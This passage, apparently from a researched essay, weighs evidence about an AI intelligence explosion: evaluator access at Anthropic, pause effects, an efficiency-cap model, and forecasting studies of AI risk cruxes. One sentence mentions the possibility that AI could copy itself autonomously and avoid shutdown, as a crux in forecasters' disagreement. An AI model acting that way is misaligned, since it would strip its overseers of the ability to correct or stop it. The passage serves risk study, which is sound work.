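Outsiders can't make most of these observations. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argued that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, and described METR's work as separate from that of the outside evaluators the company has promised to embed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company. Embedded evaluators or a subpoena could make the evidence more reliable. On the earlier figures, cutting the chance of an unreliable report from 60% to 30% raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.3.

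### A pause changes the outcome directly

An enforced pause would lower the chance of an intelligence explosion, but it would not be evidence about the returns to research. It would also delay the experiments and measurements that could provide that evidence.

The effect of a pause on the estimate for 2100 depends on its length. On the curve with a C of 50% and an h of 15 years, a ten-year pause starting now would lower the chance of an explosion by 2100 from 48% to 47%, if everything then continued as before. For a larger reduction, restrictions would have to last for most of the century, or governments would have to use the time to make an explosion permanently less likely.

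The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. A voluntary agreement among competitors is weak evidence that restrictions will last for decades. A treaty with inspections and penalties would be much stronger evidence.

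Tadepalli suggests a narrower target for policymakers. In his model, capping efficiency growth would prevent a software explosion however many new tasks AI learned to do. The returns on efficiency would have to fall by only about 6% at his central estimate, but by 60% if their true value is 2.52, the top of his 95% range. Regulators would also need to observe efficiency inside the companies, which outsiders mostly can't do now, and a software cap would not affect the slower hardware loops.

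### What forecasters said would change their minds

Some forecasters have said in advance how they would respond to new evidence. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, when superforecasters assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, their median estimate for threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median stayed at about 20%, a ratio of about 1. It rose above 50% only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, which implies a ratio of more than 4. These ratios are very rough because the study had so few participants.

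In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a larger exercise for the Forecasting Research Institute to look for such milestones. They brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The study was about existential catastrophe from AI and did not estimate the odds of an intelligence explosion, but it shows how hard it is to find evidence that both sides of such a dispute accept as important.

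Participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing "cruxes", questions whose answers should change their forecasts for 2100 and most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between their forecasts.

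Resolving one of the best cruxes should close only about 5% of the gap between two participants' forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. This is partly because a sceptic's low starting estimate limits how far she can plan to raise it. If she gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and an alarming answer on a crux a 5% chance, she can't consistently plan to raise her estimate above 2.4% after that answer (0.12% ÷ 5%). She could plan a larger change only if she thought the alarming answer less likely. Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that if one question could resolve most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

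The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their estimates. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups' estimates depended partly on whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

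In their longer-term forecasts, the sceptics and the concerned group both expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They therefore needed evidence about what happens after powerful AI arrives, since more evidence that it is coming soon would have done little to settle their disagreement.

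For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk. It makes sense to revise an estimate for that reason only if the peers have seen something new.
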